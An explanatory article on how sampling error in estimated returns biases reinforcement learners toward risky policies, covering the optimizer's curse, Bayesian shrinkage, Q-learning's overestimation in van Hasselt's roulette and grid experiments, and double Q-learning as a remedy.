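# Sampling error in estimated returns and how it biases reinforcement learning toward risky policies

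## What it means to estimate a policy's return from samples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to build game players and robot controllers, and it is now a regular part of training language models. The program isn't told how good each strategy is, so it has to estimate this from a finite set of results, which are partly luck. The largest errors tend to occur for strategies whose results vary widely or that fail badly only once in a while, and a program that acts on its estimates can come to favour those strategies just because of these errors. If luck distorted every estimate by the same amount, it would slow learning but do little other harm.

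### States, rewards and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, illustrate the basic terms with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The *state* is the robot's battery level, either high or low. The *actions* are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, going back to recharge. Each action yields a *reward*, which is always a single number. The robot gets one point for every can and minus three if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always search" or "search until the battery is low, then recharge".

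The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects in one run. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 for a successful search, which brings two cans, and −3 for running flat. If it searches three times and runs flat on the third attempt, its return is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Most work also applies *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the same run has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × (−3) = 1.37. Discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no natural end, and it makes a distant disaster count for less than an early one.

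The *value* of a state under a policy, or its expected return, is the average return over every run that could follow from that state, with each run counted according to its probability. An action has a value too: the average return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a whole policy as

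v(π) = Σ Pr(h | π) g(h),

where π is the policy, h is one possible run, g(h) is the discounted return of that run, and Pr(h | π) is the probability that the policy produces it. A learner can work out g(h) for any run it has completed. It usually cannot work out Pr(h | π), because that depends on how the world responds to its actions, so it has to make do with how often each kind of run has turned up so far.

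### Two ways of estimating a value

The obvious method, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to run the policy many times and average the returns. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of the same textbook, applies it to blackjack, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The policy takes cards until the hand totals 20 or 21. There are 200 states, defined by the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds an ace that can safely count as 11. Hands with such an ace are less common, so their estimates are less certain than the others, even though all the estimates come from the same policy and the same set of games. After 500,000 simulated games, the estimates are very close to the true values.

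Monte Carlo estimation has to wait for a run to finish, whereas bootstrapping estimates a value from one observed step plus the current estimate for the next state. (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing this with the statistical method of resampling data, which is also called bootstrapping.) Sutton and Barto explain the difference with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to be home in 15 minutes, but a slow truck makes it 23. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the driver is home, finds an error of eight minutes and, if it corrects half of each error, raises its estimate to 19. A bootstrapping learner that also corrects half of each error updates its estimate at the next landmark, a secondary road reached after ten minutes, where the driver expects another ten. The new total of 20 is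 five more than 15, so the estimate rises to 17.5. The remaining three minutes of delay can affect the highway estimate only on later drives, after the estimate for the secondary road has gone up.

The two methods can give different answers on the same data. In another of the textbook's examples, a learner has data from eight short runs. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Both methods estimate the value of B as 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B were followed by a reward of 1. Monte Carlo estimates the value of A as 0, because the only run from A returned 0. Bootstrapping estimates it as 3/4 if the learner goes over the data repeatedly until its estimates stop changing, because A led straight to B with no reward along the way.

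Sutton and Barto expect 3/4 to be the better prediction, provided that the state contains everything relevant to the future. It uses all eight runs, while the Monte Carlo answer uses only one. Bootstrapping also had lower error in their random-walk simulations, though when they wrote, nobody had proved that it learns faster in general. But bootstrapping makes the estimates depend on one another, so an error in the estimate for B causes an error in the estimate for A, and then in the estimates for states that lead to A.

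### Right on average, too high most of the time

The *bias* of an estimate is its average error over all the data sets that could have been sampled. Its *variance* measures how much the estimate varies from one such data set to another. A Monte Carlo average of independent runs has no bias. A bootstrapped estimate often has less variance, but it is usually biased until learning settles, because it is computed from other estimates that may be little more than initial guesses.

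An unbiased estimate equals the policy's true value on average over all the data sets that might have come up, but a learner has only one of them. Zhong and colleagues describe a policy that picks between two actions with equal probability. One returns 2 and the other 4, so the policy's value is 3. Suppose the first three runs return 2, 2 and 4, giving an estimate of about 2.67. A fourth run will, on average, bring the estimate to 2.75, which is still too low. Later runs reduce the early error by averaging it over more data, but they don't tend to return more than 3 to compensate for it.

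The errors need not fall evenly on both sides of the truth either. Take the can-collecting robot with a low battery and one period of its shift left. Say that a search brings two cans nine times in ten and a flat battery once in ten, while waiting always brings one can. (The textbook leaves these quantities as symbols, and the numbers are only for illustration.) The value of searching is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. Five trial searches can produce these estimates:

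| Flat batteries in five searches | Probability | Estimated value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 2 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | −1 or less | −2.5 or worse |

The estimate is unbiased because its errors, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, yet it is too high 59% of the time. *Is unbiasing estimators always justified?* suggests that people who insist on unbiased estimates probably expect errors above and below the truth to roughly balance. But an estimate lands on each side equally often only if its median matches the truth, and the median can differ from the mean. Statisticians call such estimates median-unbiased. According to *Median Regularity and Honest Inference* (2022), a sample average is median-unbiased when the outcomes are symmetric around their centre, but the robot's outcomes are far from symmetric.

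This lopsidedness is called *skewness*. Negative skew means frequent small gains and rare large losses. Positive skew, as with lottery tickets, means frequent small losses and rare large gains, so most small samples give an estimate that is too low. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, calculated how much of a negatively skewed distribution lies above its mean. For a mirror-image lognormal distribution, the share is 69% when the spread parameter is 1 and 84% when it is 2. For a heavy-tailed distribution of the "eighty-twenty" kind, it is over 90%. These figures are for single outcomes. Averaging more outcomes brings the chance of an overestimate closer to one half, though far more slowly when the tails are very heavy. With 25 searches instead of five, the robot's estimate is too high 54% of the time.

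### What more data removes

We can be uncertain about what the next search will bring and about what searches bring on average. The first is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) defines as coming from inherent randomness, and the second is *epistemic* uncertainty, which it defines as coming from a lack of data. In reinforcement learning, the inherent randomness can lie in the rewards, in the moves from state to state and in the policy's own choices. *Value Flows* (2025) measures aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of the returns. After a million searches, we would know the average almost exactly, but the next search would be as unpredictable as before.

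The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, σ, and that of uncertainty about an average is the *standard error*, which is σ/√n for n independent samples. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, uses blood sugar readings from 36 people with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, which gives a standard error of 30/√36 = 5 mg/dL. When he simulated 10,000 repeats of the survey, the averages had a standard deviation of 5.01 mg/dL, which nearly matches the formula.

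More runs reduce the standard error, σ/√n, but not σ itself, so after the same number of runs, a policy with more variable returns has a larger error. For the robot, waiting has a standard deviation of zero, so one try is enough to learn its value exactly. Searching has a standard deviation of 1.5, so its standard error is still 0.3 after 25 tries and 0.15 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and a policy with three times the standard deviation of another needs nine times as many runs for the same precision. A learner that tries all its policies equally often therefore has the least precise estimates for the policies whose returns vary most.

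In practice the learner has to estimate σ from the same few runs, and skewness makes that estimate unreliable too. The estimated return is too high exactly when all five searches succeed, which happens in 59% of cases. The observed returns are then identical, so their spread and the standard error calculated from them are both zero, and the estimate looks certain.

Patterson and colleagues demonstrate the problem with DQN, a learning algorithm that estimates action values with a neural network, on a small navigation task named PuddleWorld. They sample whole training runs rather than runs of a finished policy, but the arithmetic is the same. About 5% of training runs turned out very badly. A sample of ten has a roughly 60% chance of including none of these, and theirs included none. As a result, their estimate of the average was too high, their estimate of the variation was too low, and four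 of the confidence intervals they tried did not contain the true mean. They conclude that the only solution is to collect more runs, in this case about 20 to show the variation and 30 to get the average right.

### Preferring risk and arriving at it by mistake

Some learners take risks, or avoid them, because their designers built that into the objective. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, as *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes it, changes the criterion for judging a distribution of returns, where the ordinary approach looks only at the average. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses the criterion

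(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)],

where E stands for the average over runs. For small β this is close to the average return plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β makes the learner risk-seeking, a negative β makes it risk-averse, and as β approaches zero the ordinary objective comes back. With β = −0.5 the robot's search scores 0.50, well below the sure 1 from waiting, so the robot waits and gives up half a can per period on average. With β = +0.5 the search scores 1.81. Neither choice involves any error, since the learner could know every probability exactly and still make it.

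Risk aversion can lower the mean return only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) compares two learned policies on an eight-stage assignment problem over 10,000 test episodes. The risk-averse policy had a mean return of 2.432 and a standard deviation of 0.585, compared with 2.449 and 0.608 for the risk-neutral policy. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.006, so 10,000 episodes are barely enough to distinguish the two means.

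Sampling error can lead a learner to choose risky policies even if it aims only for the highest average return, because it gets the averages wrong. Its behaviour may look just like that of a risk-seeking learner, but given the true values it would change its policy, while the risk-seeking learner would not. Changing the objective would correct an unwanted preference for risk, but a learner whose estimates are wrong needs better estimates or a way to allow for their inaccuracy.

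Sampling error can affect policies unevenly in three ways, even when the estimates are unbiased. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance, especially those with large standard errors. This is called maximization bias. A policy with rare disasters has skewed returns, so it looks better than it is in most small samples. And when earlier results decide what the learner tries next, an option that starts badly may never get the further trials that would correct its estimate, which tends to count against risky options.

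## Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

A learner that wants the highest return will compare its estimates and pick the policy with the largest. Decision analysts choose investment projects the same way, and they call the resulting maximization bias the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced the name and showed that people who pick the highest of several unbiased estimates should expect to get less than that estimate.

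### Three options worth nothing

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example with three options that are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest is negative only if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight.

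The overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It averages 0.56 standard errors for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. If the standard error were 10, the best-looking of three options that are all worth zero would seem to be worth 8.5 on average. Someone who generates many answers with a language model and keeps the one with the highest noisy score will overestimate its quality for the same reason.

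The cause is easier to see with two options that are both worth zero, whose estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and −1 in the fourth, so it averages (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the two errors were always the same, it would average zero. Errors that options share therefore cause less bias, as when two plans for developing an oil field rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

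Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, prove the general result in one line. They use Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Taking a maximum is convex: if we average two lists entry by entry, the highest entry of the new list cannot exceed the average of the two original highest entries. So if μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are unbiased estimates of the true values μ₁ and μ₂, then

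E[max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂)] ≥ max(E[μ̂₁], E[μ̂₂]) = max(μ₁, μ₂).

In the example with two worthless options, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0. The two sides are equal only if the best option is certain to get the highest estimate. The inequality compares the winning estimate with the value of the best option, but the learner may pick a worse one, so its expected disappointment is at least the difference between the two sides.

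In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) points out that for normal and many other distributions, no method can estimate the best option's value without bias for every possible set of true values.

### Options of unequal worth

Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard error of one. The disappointments that they printed in 2006 were too low because of an error in their simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, give these figures:

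| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

Berman and colleagues split the disappointment into two parts. At a gap of 1.0, the winning estimate is on average 0.22 higher than the true value of the best option. The other 0.32 is *regret*, the value the analyst loses by sometimes choosing a worse option. When the gap is zero, the disappointment is largest but includes no regret, because every option is equally good.

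If all the estimates are equally noisy, choosing the highest is still sensible. Berman and colleagues recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages to minimize regret in their basic set-up, where two treatments have equally variable outcomes. Correcting the winner's estimate makes the forecast more accurate but does not improve the choice.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

Suppose that a safe option always returns 0 and that a gamble returns −0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. After ten samples, the gamble's estimate has a standard error of 2/√10 = 0.63. Its true value is about a third of a standard error below zero, so the gamble looks better than the safe option about 38% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the estimate would have to be more than three standard errors too high for the gamble to look better, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

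This alone does not favour risk. A gamble worth +0.2 would look worse than the safe option equally often, and the learner would wrongly turn it down. But suppose there are ten independent gambles, each worth −0.2. The chance that at least one looks better than the safe option is 1 − 0.624¹⁰, or about 99%, and the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.77. If all ten were worth +0.2, the learner would almost never turn them all down. When there are many noisy options and one safe one, the learner nearly always gambles, whether or not the gambles are better than the safe option.

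Some estimates can be noisier than others because some policies have more variable returns, or because the learner has tried some policies less often, as with rare actions in a fixed dataset. The blogger titotal simulated the effect in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), using 15 imaginary "grounded" charities and 15 "speculative" ones. The true effects in both groups had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones.

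Across ten thousand simulations, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing between the top speculative charity and the top grounded one by their estimates picked the wrong one about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities and funding the top grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing by estimate.

### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is what they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for what options of this kind are truly worth. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the result is a weighted average:

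adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard error of the estimate. α is close to 1 for a very precise estimate, which hardly changes, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which moves almost all the way to the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*.

In titotal's simulation, α is 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8 for the grounded charities and 100²/(100² + 200²) = 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior mean of zero, a grounded estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200, while a speculative estimate of 400 shrinks to 80, so the ranking reverses. The speculative charities did so badly because the highest of 15 speculative estimates averages about 388 lives, but the charity with that estimate saves only a fifth of that on average, or 78 lives. The highest grounded estimate averages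 194 lives, and the charity with that estimate saves 155 on average. After shrinkage, titotal's procedure picked a grounded charity 90% of the time, chose correctly between the two top charities 75% of the time and saved more lives than any other strategy.

Shrinkage is different from risk aversion. It depends on the ratio of s to τ, so two groups of options get the same α if one has errors twice as large as the other's and true values that vary twice as much. If the learner samples a gamble until s is close to zero, α is close to 1, however variable the gamble's outcomes are.

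Suppose that gambles like these ten are worth −0.2 on average and that their true values have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then α is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.4), or 1/11, and a winning estimate of 0.77 shrinks to −0.11, so the learner correctly keeps the safe option.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, worked out how good a newcomer has to look before it should replace an option whose value is already known:

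threshold = known value + (s²/τ²) × (known value − prior mean).

The threshold is 0 + 10 × 0.2 = 2 for the gambles with a standard deviation of 2, and only 0.02 for those with a standard deviation of 0.2. Rasmusen was writing about managers who seem too reluctant to adopt new ideas. In one of his examples, the current policy is worth 100 and new ones are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the standard error of the measurements is also 15, a new policy's measured value has to be at least 110 to justify switching. With a standard error of 40, the threshold is 171. The argument holds only if the current policy's value is known, because otherwise its estimate would have to be shrunk too.

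*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) contains a short proof that choosing the option with the highest adjusted value leads to zero disappointment on average, provided the prior is right. The adjusted value of an option is its average true value across all the situations that could have produced the same data. This holds for every option, including whichever one has the highest adjusted value. This answers an objection from a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about this remedy, that the adjusted values are just new estimates with the same problem. Choosing by adjusted values also leads, on average, to options at least as good as choosing by raw estimates. These averages run over all the true values that the prior allows, so the result is consistent with van Hasselt's point that no method is unbiased for every set of true values.

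### What a wrong prior does

If the prior is too wide, the estimates shrink too little. Suppose the true values of the gambles have a standard deviation of 0.2, but the learner believes it is 2. Then α is 10/11 instead of 1/11, the winning estimate of 0.77 shrinks only to 0.68, and the learner gambles after all. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually err in this direction, because those who know little about the options tend to choose a wide prior.

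Van Hasselt shows that a prior that treats every value as equally likely can leave most of the bias in place. He tosses two fair coins twice each and estimates the higher of their two chances of heads, which is really 0.5. The higher of the two observed frequencies averages 11/16, or 0.69. (He gives 21/32, but counting the 16 equally likely outcomes gives 11/16.) A Bayesian estimate with this prior still averages 0.66, because the prior is already optimistic about the maximum. Before any tosses, it implies that the better coin should be expected to come up heads two-thirds of the time.

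A prior can also be too pessimistic. If Rasmusen's new policies were really worth 110 on average, the right threshold with a standard error of 15 would be 90. A manager who believed the average was 90 would require a measurement of at least 110 and reject every policy that measured between 90 and 110, although each of them could be expected to beat the current one.

The learner also needs an accurate standard error. The can-collecting robot most needs the correction when all five of its trial searches succeed and it has seen no disasters. But its calculated standard error is then zero, so α equals 1 and the shrinkage formula leaves the overestimate unchanged.

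In practice, we observe only true values mixed with errors. As titotal notes, this makes the spread of each hard to estimate, and a correction that ignores shared errors will be too strong. A common solution, *empirical Bayes*, estimates the prior from many similar options. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this for online experiments at Meta and set the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment. In their tests, this method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. *SAGE* (2026) applies empirical Bayes to choosing prompts for AI agents. The noise there was larger than the spread of the true improvements, so a typical measured gain had to move more than halfway back to the average.

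A learner can avoid needing a prior by choosing an option with one set of samples and estimating its value with another. The second estimate is unbiased because luck in the first set doesn't affect it. But the learner has less data for the choice, which it still makes by comparing raw estimates. If it uses five of its ten samples to compare a gamble worth −0.2 with the safe option, its chance of wrongly preferring the gamble rises from 38% to 41%.

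### Earlier and parallel discoveries

Van Hasselt remarks that researchers have rediscovered this bias several times. In auctions it is called the *winner's curse*, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell described in 1971. The highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. Rasmusen credits Brown (1974) and Smidt (1979) with noticing that forecasts for the projects companies adopt look too optimistic, because companies reject those with low forecasts. Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984.

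The statistician Andrew Gelman also worked on the problem independently. His 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, *Evaluation of Multilevel Decision Trees*, came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and has been cited only three times. In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman calls Smith and Winkler's paper the better one but says that each had a lot of material the other lacked. Smith and Winkler studied a single choice among many options with different amounts of uncertainty, while Gelman and his co-authors studied many choices between two options each, where chance determines which choice the decision maker faces.

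Errors don't cancel out over many choices, because each choice tends to contribute an overestimate. If two options are always equally good and their estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard error of one, the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56 on average, however many choices are made. Q-learning takes this kind of maximum in every update, because it estimates action values by bootstrapping from the highest estimate in the next state.

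## Q-learning at the roulette table

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it revises that one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves toward the *target*, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the new estimate is halfway between 2 and 4.6, or 3.3.

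The target contains a maximum because it is meant to estimate what an action is worth if the learner acts as well as possible afterwards. The highest estimate would be the right number to use if the estimates were exact, but when they are noisy, it is too high on average. The update carries this overestimate into the table, where it can raise the targets for other actions.

### How the error travels back along a path

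Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large this effect can be. They were studying learners that replace the table with a neural network or another approximation, which adds errors of its own. Suppose that n actions in the next state are equally good, and that the errors in their estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −e and e. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

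c = e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). If the numbers range from −e to e instead, the average becomes 2e × n/(n + 1) − e, which is the overestimate c for n actions. It is e/3 for two actions and 2e/3 for five, and it approaches e as the number of actions grows. The target multiplies c by γ.

This is the worst case. There is no overestimate if the best action is so much better than the others that its error range doesn't overlap theirs. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected overestimation to be a bigger problem in navigation, where several moves often lead to equally good places, than in board games, where few moves are usually good.

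Suppose the learner follows a path to a goal and adds an overestimate of c at each state on the way. The value of the last action is correct, since nothing follows it. The value of the action before it is too high by γc. One step earlier, the error is γ times this amount plus another γc, or γc + γ²c. On a long path the error approaches γc/(1 − γ), which is 19c when γ is 0.95.

Errors much smaller than this can spoil the policy. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the correct values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from it, and far from the goal neighbouring values are almost equal. A slight overestimate can then make a step away from the goal look better than a step toward it. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how small e must be to avoid this at the start of a path when all later values are correct. For a path of 60 steps with five actions in each state, e must be below 0.00943,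 less than 1% of the reward, even with the most favourable discount factor. For ten steps the limit is 0.065.

In a simulation, a robot had to drive around an obstacle to reach a goal. Learning failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98. The simulation showed the predicted limits on γ even though it broke many of the assumptions behind the calculations, which include independent errors and moves with predictable results.

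### 170 ways to lose five cents

An exact table has the same problem if the rewards are random, as van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010). His first experiment was a game of roulette with 171 actions: 170 different $1 bets, and walking away, which ends the game and pays nothing. A bet on a single number pays back $36 with probability 1/38, an expected $0.947, so it loses 5.3 cents on average. The other bets have the same average loss, except for one that loses 7.9 cents. The player returns to the same state after every bet and never runs out of money.

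The correct value of walking away is zero. The correct value of nearly every bet is −$0.053, because the best thing to do after betting is to walk away. Van Hasselt set γ to 0.95, started all the estimates at zero and updated all 171 actions once in each trial. He tried two schedules for the learning rate, where n is the number of updates that an estimate has had. These are the results after 100,000 trials, averaged over ten runs:

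| Learning rate | Q-learning's estimates for the bets | Correct value of nearly all bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | $22.63 to $22.67 | −$0.05 |
| 1/n^0.8 | $9.58 to $9.64 | −$0.05 |

Such an error can start in the first trial. If the learner samples the 38 single-number bets separately, there is a 64% chance that at least one wins. The first learning rate is 1, so a winning bet's estimate jumps to $35. In the second trial, every bet's target includes the discounted value of that estimate, 0.95 × $35 = $33.25. With a learning rate of 1/2, a bet that has lost both times has an estimated value of $15.63.

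### Why the learning rate matters

With a learning rate of 1/n, each estimate is the average of all its past targets, so the early, very wrong ones count as much as the latest. The later targets aren't much better, because they contain the same error. If the estimates for all the bets are too high by the same amount, a new target is 95% as wrong as the current estimate, and an update removes only 5% × α of the error. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same factor for the remaining error, 1 − α(1 − γ), in a general bound on how early errors fade.

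If all the bets share an error after 1,000 trials, multiplying these factors together shows that 79% of it remains at trial 100,000 with the 1/n schedule and 22% with the 1/n^0.8 schedule, even if maximization adds no new error in the meantime. With 1/n, halving the error takes about a million times as many trials as the learner has already done, since (2²⁰)^−0.05 = 1/2.

*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier bounds on the number of samples Q-learning needs. Even-Dar and Mansour's 2003 bound for the 1/n schedule contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 2²⁰, again about a million, when γ is 0.95. Their bound for schedules like 1/n^0.8 has no such exponential factor. But these schedules give more weight to recent results, which keeps the estimates noisier, so taking the maximum keeps adding new error. Van Hasselt concludes that a better schedule speeds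 up learning without removing the cause of the bias.

### Why the learner keeps betting

The estimate for walking away is exact because the reward is always zero and no other state follows. Every bet is overestimated because it leads back to a state with 170 noisy estimates. A learner that follows its estimates therefore never leaves the table. If a policy of betting forever loses 5.3 cents per bet, its true value is −0.053/(1 − 0.95), or about −$1.05.

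Q-learning overestimates actions that lead to a choice among noisy estimates, even if the actions' own rewards aren't random. At the roulette table, these are the actions that let the player keep gambling. If the player could pay a fixed 5.3 cents to stay at the table without betting, Q-learning would value that about as highly as a bet, because both lead to the same state. If a single bet ended the game, its estimated value would be an ordinary sample average, which is unbiased.

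Van Hasselt points out that the same overestimates can occur when rewards are fixed but the moves between states are random. He also distinguishes these overestimates from deliberate optimism about actions the learner has hardly tried, since Q-learning still overestimated the roulette bets after trying each one 100,000 times.

### A grid with costly steps

Van Hasselt's second experiment used a three-by-three grid. The learner starts in the lower left corner and can move in four directions, but a move off the grid leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1. In the upper right corner, any action gives 5 and ends the run. The best policy takes four steps to that corner and one final action there, so it earns an average of (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2 per action. With γ at 0.95, the starting state is worth about 0.36.

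In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) repeated this experiment and found that Q-learning overestimated the starting state's value by 14.43. No state in the grid has a true value above 5. A learner that values the other squares more than the goal will delay finishing and take more of the random steps, although it loses an average of 1 on each.

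Wagenbach and Sabatelli nearly removed the error without changing the maximum. With a learning rate fixed at 0.05, the estimate was only 0.095 too high, and the learner earned more. This may be partly because a lucky first reward of +10 then raises an estimate by 0.5, rather than by the full 10 as under either of van Hasselt's schedules. Lowering γ to 0.6 reduced the error to 1.25, but a low γ can also change which policy is best. They picked these settings after trying several on a problem whose true values they knew, and in practice those values are seldom known.

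### Choosing with one table and evaluating with another

*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) traces the bias to the use of a single table both for picking the best next action and for judging its value. The lucky number that gets an action picked then also goes into the target. Van Hasselt's remedy, *double Q-learning*, keeps two tables, A and B, and works as follows:

1. In state s, choose an action a using both tables, and observe the reward r and the next state s′. Van Hasselt averaged the two tables for this and usually took the action with the highest average.
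2. Pick one of the tables at random to update. Suppose it is A.
3. Find a*, the action with the highest estimate in table A for state s′.
4. Look up the value of a* in table B, and use it to update table A: Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α × [r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)].
5. If the random pick was B, do steps 3 and 4 with the tables exchanged. Then continue from s′.

The update selects the action with the highest value in table A, then uses that action's value from table B in the target instead of the maximum. Table B is trained on different samples.

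This is the earlier remedy of choosing with one set of samples and evaluating with another, and a short proof shows that it can't overestimate a single choice on average. Let μ_j be the true value of option j, and suppose that A and B contain unbiased estimates from separate samples. B's estimate for whichever option A picks is then unbiased too, so

E[B(a*)] = Σ P(a* = j) μ_j ≤ max μ_j.

The sum is a weighted average of the true values, so it cannot exceed the largest one. It equals that value only if A always picks one of the best options. Otherwise, the estimate is too low on average.

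In the earlier example, a learner chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble worth −0.2 with a standard deviation of 2. If it uses all ten samples of the gamble for one estimate, the higher of the two options' estimates averages +0.16. If it splits the samples into two sets of five, it has a 0.41 chance of picking the gamble, so the double estimate averages 0.41 × (−0.2) = −0.08.

In the roulette game, double Q-learning came close to the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not significantly underestimate them. The actions' true values are all between −$0.079 and zero, so picking the wrong action can't lower a target by much.

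In the grid, by contrast, van Hasselt noticed that Double Q-learning's estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to 0.36 than Q-learning's, although it earned much more. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's repetition, Double Q-learning's estimate was 7.22 too low. Underestimating values makes further steps look worse than they are, which encourages the learner to head for the goal. Both of van Hasselt's tests reward caution, because the best policy is to head for the goal in this grid and to walk away in roulette.

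In blackjack, taking another card is sometimes the better choice. Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that double Q-learning underestimated action values in this game too and played too defensively, standing on hands when it should have drawn. It earned less than Q-learning with a small fixed learning rate, which slightly overestimated action values.

Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values, under conditions much like those for ordinary Q-learning. The proof about a single choice doesn't carry over exactly to the early stages, because each table learns from targets that contain the other's estimates, so their errors are not fully independent. Double Q-learning also needs a second table, and each table gets only half of the updates. Van Hasselt argues that this wastes no data, since the learner can use both tables to choose its actions.

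### When an overestimate changes the policy

If every estimate in the table were too high by $22, the learner would rank the actions the same way and behave as if the estimates were correct. In roulette, the estimates for the bets differ by only four cents after 100,000 trials, so the bias hardly affects which bet looks best. It does harm because it raises the estimates for the bets but not for the one action that ends the game.

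Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, study uneven errors in a small problem where the learner can stop and get nothing, go left, or go right. Each side leads to a state with several equally good actions, whose rewards are normally distributed. In their simulations, rewards average −0.1 on the left and +0.1 on the right. With γ at 0.9, going left is worth −0.09 and going right is worth +0.09, so the learner should go right.

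They proved a lower bound on how much Q-learning overestimates a side with k actions when the rewards have a standard deviation of σ and the learner has tried each action about N times:

overestimate ≥ 0.68 × γσ√(ln k)/√N.

In one of their settings, the left side has ten actions and a standard deviation of 4. After 100 tries of each action, the bound is 0.37, about twice the true difference of 0.18 between the two sides. The right side has five actions and a standard deviation of 1, so its overestimate tends to be much smaller. The learner can therefore keep preferring the noisy side for a long time, even though that side loses on average.

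The bound depends more on noise than on the number of actions. Doubling σ doubles it, while going from ten actions to a hundred raises it by only 41%. The proof assumes the 1/n schedule and sufficiently even exploration, and it covers one choice followed by one random reward. Longer chains of decisions are harder to analyse because the learner keeps averaging the results of earlier maximums.

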